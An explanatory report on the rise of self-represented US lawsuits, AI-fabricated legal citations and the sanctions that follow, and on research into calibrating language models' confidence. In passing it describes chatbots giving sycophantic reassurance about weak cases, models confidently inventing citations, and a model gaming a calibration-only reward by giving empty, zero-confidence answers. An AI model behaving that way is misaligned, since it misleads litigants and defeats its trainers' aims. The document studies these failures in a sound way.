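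### A rise in lawsuits without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of new cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose 79%, from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

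Nearly all of the extra cases came from people who were suing. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year between 2015 and 2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The increase was concentrated in types of case where people had often gone without a lawyer before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and hardly affected specialised types such as patent disputes.

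*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise in about 2.8 million federal filings. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release and an average of 16.9% over the almost three years after it. By the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, the share had reached 22.3%. That share is higher than Shah and Levy's figure for the same year partly because Cohen-Sasson counted only original filings, which leaves out cases that began in another court.

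Shah and Levy also looked for AI-generated text in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They ran 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% by early 2026 (95% confidence interval about 13% to 24%). These figures don't measure how many self-represented litigants use AI, because the sample includes complaints written by lawyers and the archive it came from underrepresents complaints by people without lawyers.

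### What the 158% measures

Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 together generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI. A docket is the court's running list of everything that happens in a case. The comparison covers the 54 of 94 federal districts with complete data. Averaged over the whole period since late 2022, the increase was 64%.

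Most of the 158% increase comes from a rise in the number of cases. Entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3, or 38%. Since 2.58 ÷ 1.38 is about 1.87, the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87%. Entries also include the other side's responses and the judge's orders, so the 158% figure doesn't measure how many documents self-represented people filed or how many of those a chatbot wrote.

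The number of entries per case also rose when both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5. Lawyers use AI too, and Shah and Levy think easier drafting may explain both increases. Self-represented cases used to have fewer entries than the others and now have slightly more. But they don't take any longer to finish, so courts seem to be keeping up with the extra work so far.

### Did AI cause the increase?

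Shah and Levy write that they cannot identify a causal effect because everyone gained access to the same chatbots at once, leaving no comparison group. Yet they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that their data can't show that technology drove the increase, and offers two other explanations.

One possible explanation is economic hardship. American households' debts have grown since 2021, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. But that should have increased the number of self-represented defendants, which instead fell. The share of cases without a lawyer was also no higher in 2023 than in 2022, although debts were already growing. Hardship could still lead people to sue, for example over a foreclosure, and filings without lawyers did rise around the 2008 recession. Georgetown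 Law puts that rise at 42% between 2008 and 2012. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites court statistics for a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Both are well below the recent 79% rise.

The other explanation is that federal agencies have cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law since early 2025, leaving people to bring their own cases. This fits the large jump in 2025 but can't explain the earlier jump to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024.

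Georgetown Law also doubts the AI detector because the accuracy study that Shah and Levy cite did not test it on legal text. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely resolves this doubt for documents written by lawyers. That result is less reassuring for self-represented people, because the sample contains fewer of their complaints and Georgetown Law cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged the work of people writing in a second language.

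AI probably contributed to the increase, given the timing of the increase and the types of case involved, but no one knows by how much. The increase reached almost every state, which rules out a local cause but not a national one such as the economy. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that no one can yet say whether AI is driving litigation that would not otherwise have come to court. Researchers could start by asking new plaintiffs whether they would have sued without a chatbot.

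### How complaints that look AI-written fare

Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. The table covers cases that finished within 180 days of filing.

| Outcome | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Cohen-Sasson asked more narrowly whether complaints that look AI-written do worse than others filed in the same period. He had the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a mixed category of cases under other federal laws. He didn't know who had used AI, so he looked for three features common in AI-generated prose: sentences of similar length, certain telltale words, and a varied vocabulary. He ranked each complaint from 0 to 1 on each feature, with 1 the most AI-like, and flagged those whose ranks added up to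 more than 2.25, so a complaint with ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would just qualify.

Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so the useful figure is how much the share of flagged complaints rose after its release. Among complaints written freely instead of on a court's form, it rose by 13.9 percentage points. The three features also began to appear together much more often than they would by chance, which is good evidence of a common cause. The flagged share correlates strongly with the number of ChatGPT users, but this is weaker evidence, because any two things that rise steadily over the same three years will correlate.

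| Freely written complaints since ChatGPT | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, of cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last row shows the win rate from Cohen-Sasson, which is higher than Shah and Levy's only because it leaves out dismissals and settlements. Flagged complaints won about 3 of 47 judgments and the rest won about 28 of 333, numbers too small to show a difference. The gaps in dismissals and early endings are larger than chance would easily produce.

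They may still be misleading, because the analysis includes only finished cases. AI-style complaints became more common over time, so more of them are recent, and recent cases that have already finished must have finished quickly, as dismissals tend to do. Suppose every complaint, whoever wrote it, is equally likely to be dismissed after six months or to end some other way after 18 months. Dismissals would then make up half of the finished cases filed two years before the data end, but all of those filed one year before. If half of the flagged complaints and 30% of the others were filed one year before, and the rest two years before, the dismissal rates among finished cases would be 67% and 59%, an eight-point gap with no real difference in quality.

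The comparison probably also errs in the other direction, because misclassified complaints would hide part of any true difference between the groups. Flagged complaints made up 17.5% of the finished cases, so if AI accounts for about 14 points of that, roughly a fifth of them had the style without AI's help. Some of the unflagged complaints must also have had help from AI. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that the results may change as more cases finish. Comparing complaints filed in the same month would be a simple improvement.

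The two studies' findings on dismissals are consistent. If 17.5% of complaints are dismissed 7.5 points more often than the rest, the overall dismissal rate rises by only 1.3 points, which could easily be part of the increase from 60% to 63% that Shah and Levy report.

### Weaker cases or worse advice

If the difference in dismissals is real, AI could be making complaints worse or leading people to file weaker claims. These two possibilities would affect the people involved very differently.

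Suppose 100 people would have sued without AI, and judges would have dismissed 54 of their cases. AI makes drafting easy, so another 50 people sue, and judges dismiss 40 of those cases. The dismissal rate rises from 54% to 63%, but the original 100 people are no worse off, and ten more people have claims that survive. Alternatively, suppose only the original 100 people sue, but a chatbot fills their complaints with citations where the court wanted facts, and judges dismiss 63 cases. The dismissal rate is again 63%, but nine people have lost claims that might have survived.

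Cohen-Sasson considers both possibilities and says he cannot separate them with his data. Federal judges decide at this stage whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and a chatbot can add case law more easily than it can find out what happened to the plaintiff. That would explain why flagged complaints contain more citations but do no better. But 79% of flagged complaints came from people appearing for the first time in his sample, compared with 70% of the others, which suggests that AI is bringing in new plaintiffs.

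A weak claim may also reach court because of bad advice about whether to sue. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that two things used to stop such claims: writing a complaint took a lot of work, and a lawyer might have told the person that the case was poor. AI removes the work, and a sycophantic chatbot may tell the person that the case is good.

Some people will sue on a claim they know is weak because, as with Dela Torre's motions, filing costs little compared with what they might win. The federal filing fee is $405. To measure overconfidence, we would therefore need to know how likely plaintiffs thought they were to win when they filed, not just how many weak cases there were.

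The only evidence that using AI has ruined people's legal claims is anecdotal. James Tyminski, a lawyer who represents defendants in Ohio, described a woman who filed five or six very long amended complaints that he thinks she wrote with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. He believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer, and because he was on the other side, he had no obvious reason to overstate the strength of her claim.

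### Why readers can't see that a citation is false

Fabricated citations are the clearest evidence that AI has misled litigants, because anyone with the right records can check them. They are also an unusually plain example of overconfidence.

A citation to an American court decision gives the names of the parties, the volume and page where the decision appears, and usually the court and year. Suppose a model rates it likely that some court has ruled on a point, but has no particular case to draw on. To write a citation, it still has to generate a volume number. If it gives 50 volumes equal probability, the number it prints has a 2% chance of being right but looks the same as one with a 99% chance. A lawyer writing from memory might leave a gap and look the case up later, but a complete citation has no way to show doubt, and readers assume somebody has found the decision.

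The implied confidence is therefore close to 100%, whatever the model's probabilities were. The user doesn't see those probabilities, which may be more informative here than in most answers because a court decision has only one correct volume and page.

Careful reading does little to reveal fake citations. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, recalled a brief that at first "seemed to make a lot of sense" but cited non-existent cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. If a judge can't tell from the text, a layperson has little chance, especially without a judge's access to a legal database and habit of using it.

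Asking the chatbot to confirm the case is not enough, as the invented decision in Dela Torre's filing showed. Lawyers have made the same mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The court fined them and their firm $5,000.

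Checking that a cited case exists catches only some of the errors. In *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka*, an Arizona appeal, Jeffrey Kotchka challenged his sister's appointment to manage their mother's estate. Six of the eight citations in his brief were faulty, but only two were to cases that did not exist. The other faults included citing real cases that did not support his point and misstating what had happened in them. He would have had to read and understand the decisions to find those faults.

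### How often legal answers are wrong

*Large Legal Fictions* by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) was an early attempt to measure how often language models invent law. Several of the same researchers then tested research tools sold to lawyers, which are supposed to base their answers on real legal documents. They found the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The researchers first released these results in 2024 and published them in a journal in 2025, and today's tools may well be more accurate.

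Neither study tested current chatbots with a layperson's questions about their own case. In Demir's more recent test, from 2026, generative models often chose a wrong statement about a case when none of the options was correct. But the test was deliberately hard, so it doesn't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use either.

Even a low error rate can be a serious problem for a litigant, because a brief usually has several citations and a single false one can be enough for a penalty. If each citation has an independent 5% chance of being false, a brief with eight citations, like Kotchka's, has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of containing no false ones. At a 1% error rate, that chance rises to 92%, so about one such brief in 13 would still contain a false citation. A chatbot that is right 99% of the time deserves a good deal of trust on a single question, but its user should still check every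 citation.

### Fines, lost appeals and warnings

The penalties for false citations vary widely. In August 2025 a judge warned Paul Kimmel, a self-represented defendant in Michigan, that one of his filings had errors typical of AI, and told him to verify his citations. By November he had cited dozens more false or misrepresented cases, and the judge ordered him to explain himself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* gives long extracts from the decision that followed in *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel*.

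Kimmel blamed editing mistakes and secondary sources for the false citations, and did not admit to using AI. His explanation also contained misleading citations. The judge didn't believe him, but she didn't need to decide the point, because the rules require anyone who signs a filing to make reasonable inquiries first. She wrote that it would have been worse if he had invented the citations himself. She fined him $2,900, or $100 for each of the 29 false citations, and said the rate would double if it happened again.

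In Arizona, Kotchka admitted that he had used AI and checked nothing. Furuya (2026) wrote for the court in *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka* that AI can give self-represented people a "false sense of confidence", and accepted that many of them have no convenient access to a legal database. The court still held him to the same standard as a lawyer. It struck out the faulty citations and ruled against him because nothing else supported his arguments. It also ordered him to pay his sister's costs and the part of her legal fees that the false citations had caused. If he had a good argument, the court never considered it, which could have hurt him more than the fees and costs.

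The court might have been more lenient if he had corrected the brief or offered to withdraw the appeal after his sister's lawyers pointed out the false citations in their reply. Admitting the mistake isn't always enough. In *Varma v. The Bank of New York Mellon*, a married couple in California apologised to an appeal court for their false citations, but they contradicted themselves and lost credibility, according to *Appeal Sanctions*, a post on a California legal-fees blog. On 27 August 2026 the court ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal. It left the trial court to set the amount, according to California Courts' *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

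In another California case, *Sheerer v. Panas*, Panas told the court that the false citations in his brief came from an AI tool he had used to write it. In March 2026 the California Court of Appeal (2026) warned self-represented people, as it had already warned lawyers, not to file any citation they have not read and verified. It imposed no penalty, according to *Sanctions*, a post on the same blog. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state courts were also avoiding big fines for people without lawyers at that time. But litigants can't easily predict how a court will respond. Mealey's *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (2026) describes three state appeal courts that handled such errors differently: one dismissed the case, one imposed thousands of dollars in fees and one gave only a warning.

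Fines are still uncommon. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, counted at least 24 self-represented people in the United States who had to pay money for misusing AI between mid-2023 and March 2026, more than half of them since December 2025. The largest payment was over $66,000, in a dispute about the rights to one-character website names. The judge said the litigation was in bad faith, and the plaintiff had kept citing false cases after apologising for them, so his payment is a poor guide to what an honest beginner would face.

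A fine also deters only people who suspect an error. Suppose checking a citation costs $20 in time and travel to a law library, and a false one brings a fine of $100. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 20%. Someone who believes the chatbot is right 99% of the time expects to lose only $1 by not checking, so they don't check, even if the real chance of an error is 30%, which makes the expected fine $30. A warning from a judge should correct that belief, although it wasn't enough for Kimmel.

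### What the database of false citations leaves out

Most published totals come from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, whose work Robert (2026) describes in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. His database listed 712 court decisions worldwide in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. It had grown by 433 since mid-July, about five a day. In June, around 60% of the American cases involved people without lawyers and 40% lawyers.

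Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. It therefore omits false citations that nobody noticed, that a judge ignored, or that the parties dealt with before any ruling. Some of the growth in recorded cases must also come from judges and opponents checking more often than they did in 2023.

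The database can't be used to estimate how risky it is to use AI in court, because it doesn't count the people who used AI without a problem. Its total is small next to the 41,490 federal cases without a lawyer in 2025 alone, even though it covers several years and includes state courts. False citations could be rare, or courts could be missing most of them. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would give a real error rate, which Shah and Levy plan to measure in later work.

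We also can't learn much from the list about the litigants' character or motives. Charlotin told Strom that many of the self-represented people on the list are vexatious litigants, who sue repeatedly without good grounds, and that the false citations are often only one reason for a penalty. Chatbots may have helped such people file more without making them more confident.

### Litigants whom AI has helped

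Nobody keeps a similar list of successes, though Strom mentions reports of people who have won with AI's help. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, has done fairly well with it. He believes that universities rejected his son because of his race, and none of the roughly 80 lawyers and legal organisations he approached would take the case. He and his son used AI to sue four universities in early 2025. Law360 Pulse reports that he has won several procedural points and partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

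The litigant, a Google manager, hasn't won a case yet, and he is probably better than most people at getting good work out of a chatbot. But he had no lawyer to use instead, so comparing AI's help with a good lawyer's isn't relevant. He says AI also found errors in the other side's filings and helped him respond to threats that he would have to pay the other side's legal fees. An overconfident chatbot can mislead someone like him, but so can an opposing lawyer, and he would have had more trouble answering that lawyer without AI.

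Scanlon, who had caught the brief with non-existent cases, also said she had seen better pleadings from people without lawyers, and "more informed responses to motions to dismiss". This is one judge's impression, but it suggests that the same tools are making filings clearer and adding false information to them, sometimes in the same document.

More people may also be benefiting from going to court. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900 by mid-2025, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Georgetown Law says outcomes may be improving, because the share of settlements is higher and the share of losses is lower. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard by a court is valuable in itself, even for people who lose.

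A settlement doesn't prove that a claim was good, however. Kristin White, a lawyer who defends employers, told Strom that cases against self-represented people cost about 10% to 15% more than usual, because these people file more motions and demand larger settlements. Another defence lawyer, Minh Vu, said she got responses to her filings within an hour. A company facing such costs and rapid filings may pay to end a weak case. The payment helps the plaintiff either way, but it counts as better access to justice only if the claim was sound.

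AI seems to help litigants most reliably when they can judge the result for themselves. The Arizona court that penalised Kotchka listed checking grammar, suggesting clearer wording and summarising long documents among the ways AI can help people without lawyers. Someone who knows what happened to them can see whether a chatbot has described it correctly, but they are much less able to check its account of a court decision they have never read.

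## Training models to state confidence accurately

A litigant would have less need to check every citation if a chatbot reliably marked the ones it was unsure of. Researchers have several ways to bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy, and some have cut the measured gap by more than 80% on medical and legal questions. Most of those results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions. Models are overconfident partly because of how developers train and test them.

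### Why guessing pays

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to give better answers, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a pretrained model will make some false statements even if its training text contains no errors. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

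Pretraining should leave a model's probabilities fairly well calibrated. If they were consistently too high or too low, rescaling them would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 fit this argument. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's token probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

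Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining confident errors to how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. It scores 70 if it admits that it doesn't know those 30, and about 76 if it guesses, but guessing also produces about 24 wrong answers. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will pick the one that guesses. Of ten widely used tests that researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with some invented details. Letting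 the model search the web doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still raise the score when the search finds nothing.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points away for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The test's designer chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

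p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula), and 9 points at t = 0.9. With a penalty of 3, the model that guessed in the example above would score 76 − 72 = 4, while the one that answered "I don't know" would still score 70.

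The best threshold depends on what people will do with the answer. In the earlier emergency example, advice to stay home prevents 5 units of harm compared with a hospital visit when it is right and adds 95 when it is wrong. Wrong advice therefore adds 19 times as much harm as right advice prevents, so t = 0.95. A chatbot should give that advice only if it is more than 95% sure.

Kalai and colleagues think basing every penalty on real harm is impractical, because the harm differs between users and uses. They would accept somewhat arbitrary confidence thresholds as long as the question states them. Testers could then check whether a model answers and abstains correctly at several thresholds, without asking it for a probability. The proposal depends on developers changing the well-known tests they compete on, because adding a specialised test of honesty would have little effect if nine others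 still rewarded guessing.

### How post-training raises confidence

Training on human ratings can also make models overconfident. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that would be rated highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn better ratings by sounding sure without being right more often.

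Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from earlier research that this kind of tuning harms calibration even when it improves accuracy. They also point to the conversational format, since models tuned for conversation are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. The harm may depend on how confidence is measured, because the confidence that tuned models state in words is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities.

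Rewarding only correct answers, as developers do when training models to reason through mathematics and code, can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on factual questions. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But on six other sets of questions, its accuracy hardly changed and its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

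The fall in ECE to 0.37 is misleading, because the model had learned to state almost complete confidence every time. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, which here is 37%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns that ECE can fall during training just because accuracy rises. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

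### Rescaling confidence after training

The cheapest correction leaves the model alone and adjusts its numbers afterwards. For a multiple-choice question, a model computes a raw score z for each option and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

probability of option k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T),

where the sum runs over all the options. For raw scores of 6, 2, 1 and 0, the top option has a probability of 97% when T is 1 and 53% when T is 4. The same option stays on top, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. Researchers choose the T that best fits a set of questions with known answers.

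In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tried this on medical exam questions with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais, which its developers adapted for Arabic.

| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC | Options kept for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.734 | 63% |
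| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.646 | 78% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.600 | 86% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.579 | 89% |

Adjusting confidence with a single number removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. Before this correction, Qwen was more than 99% confident on 69% of the English questions and got about a third of those wrong. The last column shows a different method, described below.

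However, the corrected numbers are not equally useful. For Jais in Arabic, 98% of them fell close to 30%, which is its overall accuracy and not far above chance. A reader can tell from them that Jais is usually wrong, but not which of its answers are right. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found the same problem with questions about medical images, where methods that pushed confidence towards the average accuracy got a low ECE but could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

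Qwen's confidence in English was more informative. When Mariya counted only the 20% of questions on which the model was most confident, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. Temperature scaling did not contribute to that gain, because Mariya ranked the questions by the gap between the top two scores, and dividing every gap by T leaves the ranking unchanged.

Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, maps each level of stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level on questions with known answers, while ensuring that higher confidence never maps to lower accuracy. If answers at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, it replaces 90% with 70%. It needs only the model's stated confidence, so outsiders can apply it to a commercial model that doesn't provide token probabilities.

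Fitting a curve to adjust a model's stated confidence does not always help. On one set of medical image questions in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence from 0.325 to 0.233. ECE rose from 0.218 to 0.250 for the larger 8B version and barely changed for the 32B version. The rise for the 8B model is within the variation between repeated tests, but the adjustment showed no sign of a benefit. Fitting a flexible curve to a limited number of examples can add about as much error as it removes.

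Medical training does not guarantee good calibration. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a model adapted for medical images had an average ECE of 44.3%, compared with 27.7% for a general model, Molmo-7B. The researchers' method reduced the medical model's ECE to 26.2%, but its AUROC rose only from 0.495 to 0.551, little better than chance. The researchers suspect that medical training made the model more overconfident, but the two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't confirm it.

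### Comparing repeated answers

A patient who describes symptoms in a chat gets prose, not a letter, and a model can phrase the same advice in many ways. One solution is to put the same question to the model several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how much they disagree. Semantic entropy does this with the formula

−Σ s ln s,

where s is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven agree, two give a second answer and one gives a third, it is 0.80. If all ten differ, it is 2.30.

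Comparing repeated answers would have caught DeepSeek's guesses at Kalai's birthday, which changed each time. It should also catch many fabricated citations, if the invented volume or page number changes between attempts. But it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) notes that models can produce false answers with low measured uncertainty. In the triage tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed an asthma emergency every time it had to choose a letter, so comparing its answers would not have exposed the error. Repeating a question ten times also costs about ten times as much.

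The same paper proposes a way to turn such uncertainty scores into a rule for abstaining. The developer picks an acceptable error rate, then uses questions with known answers to find a cut-off for the score. The model answers only when its uncertainty is below the cut-off. With high probability, the error rate among the questions it answers stays within the chosen rate, provided that new questions come from the same population as those used to set the cut-off.

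### Giving a set of possible answers

Conformal prediction offers a similar guarantee by returning a set of answers instead of one. Suppose a researcher has 99 questions with known answers and wants 90% coverage, meaning that the set should contain the right answer 90% of the time. They record the probability the model gave to the correct option on each question, then find the highest value that at least 90 of the 99 probabilities reach or exceed. If that value is 15%, the set for each new question includes every option the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

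The guarantee holds however poor the model is, but a poor model needs larger sets to meet it. Mariya found coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But to reach 90% coverage, Qwen had to keep an average of 63% of the options in English, and Jais 89% in Arabic. Choosing options at random would reach the same coverage by keeping 90% of them. Two-thirds of the sets for Jais in Arabic included every option, so a patient would learn nothing from them.

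The 90% is also an average over all questions. If 80% of questions concern common illnesses, the sets for those have 95% coverage, and the other questions concern rare illnesses, coverage for the rare illnesses can be as low as 70% and still meet the guarantee (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90). A patient with a rare illness would see the same 90% figure.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training itself. Their model writes an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and the outcome. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

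p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term penalizes the model for stating any confidence other than p, so the reward is highest when q equals p. The reward is then p², so the model also gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, and 0.43 if it states 95%. An answer with a 40% chance can earn at most 0.16 on average. Under the usual reward for correctness alone, the first answer would earn an average of 0.70 whatever confidence the model stated.

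This reward doesn't teach a model to stay silent, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right, labelled as 10%, still earns slightly more on average than no correct answer. The user sees the guess and its low confidence, and a developer who wants silence can hide answers below a confidence threshold. For comparison, the researchers tried giving 1 point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. The ECE was still 0.31, probably because such a reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

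The reward for accuracy turned out to be essential. When the researchers rewarded calibration alone across the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated and always wrong. The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it has no upper limit on its penalties. With that score in place of the squared gap, an honest answer has an expected reward of

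p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative whenever p is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is better. In a small experiment on predicting random draws, a model trained with this rule stopped making real predictions. On ordinary factual questions it did not collapse, but it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the model trained with the squared gap.

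The table compares ordinary training for correctness with training that includes the confidence reward.

| Model and training questions | ECE, same kind of question | ECE, new kinds of question | Accuracy, same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 63.0% → 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 | 72.9% → 72.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B, factual | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.20 | 61.7% → 61.3% |
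| Qwen3-8B, factual | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 62.7% → 61.8% |

The improvement came with almost no loss of accuracy. For the factual questions, the researchers had removed some of the passages that contained the answers, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Asking an ordinarily trained model to write the same analysis of its doubts lowered its expected calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

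The gain was smaller on new kinds of question, and an ECE of 0.21 is still high. On those questions, the model could also state confidences in contradictory answers that added up to more than 100%. A single test can mislead. On another question set, which covered common sense, the ordinarily trained model looked well calibrated because it always stated 85% to 100% confidence and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

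Other researchers have had mixed results with this approach. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a similar reward barely changed the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B, which stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps while its accuracy varied from 69% to 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so this shows only that the method doesn't work automatically. When they instead trained the same original model directly on examples with suitable confidence values, they got an expected calibration error of 0.031.

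Part of the difficulty may be that models use very few numbers. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence values stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. If a model nearly always writes 95%, reinforcement learning has few examples of other values to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such training improved the Brier score and ECE on mathematics problems but made AUROC worse. All three improved when the model was taught to use a wider range of numbers before reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that developers should stop training models to express confidence as text, because even models trained for calibration tend to give the same few values to right and wrong answers.

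Researchers have begun to adapt these rewards for medicine. *CARE* (2026) adds a calibration reward to the usual reward for correct answers about medical images. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats confidence as a bet, penalizing the model far more for a confident wrong diagnosis than for a hesitant one.

### Better calibration and wrong legal citations

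For law, the clearest before-and-after figures come from Demir, whose test asks what an earlier court decision held and sometimes leaves out the correct statement. He trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 such items in two ways. In one, it learned to match the probabilities given by Jev, the model that writes no text. In the other, it learned from the correct answers.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE | Accuracy | Chose a statement when none was correct | Abstained when one was correct |
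|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.504 | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 0.025 | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.023 | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% |

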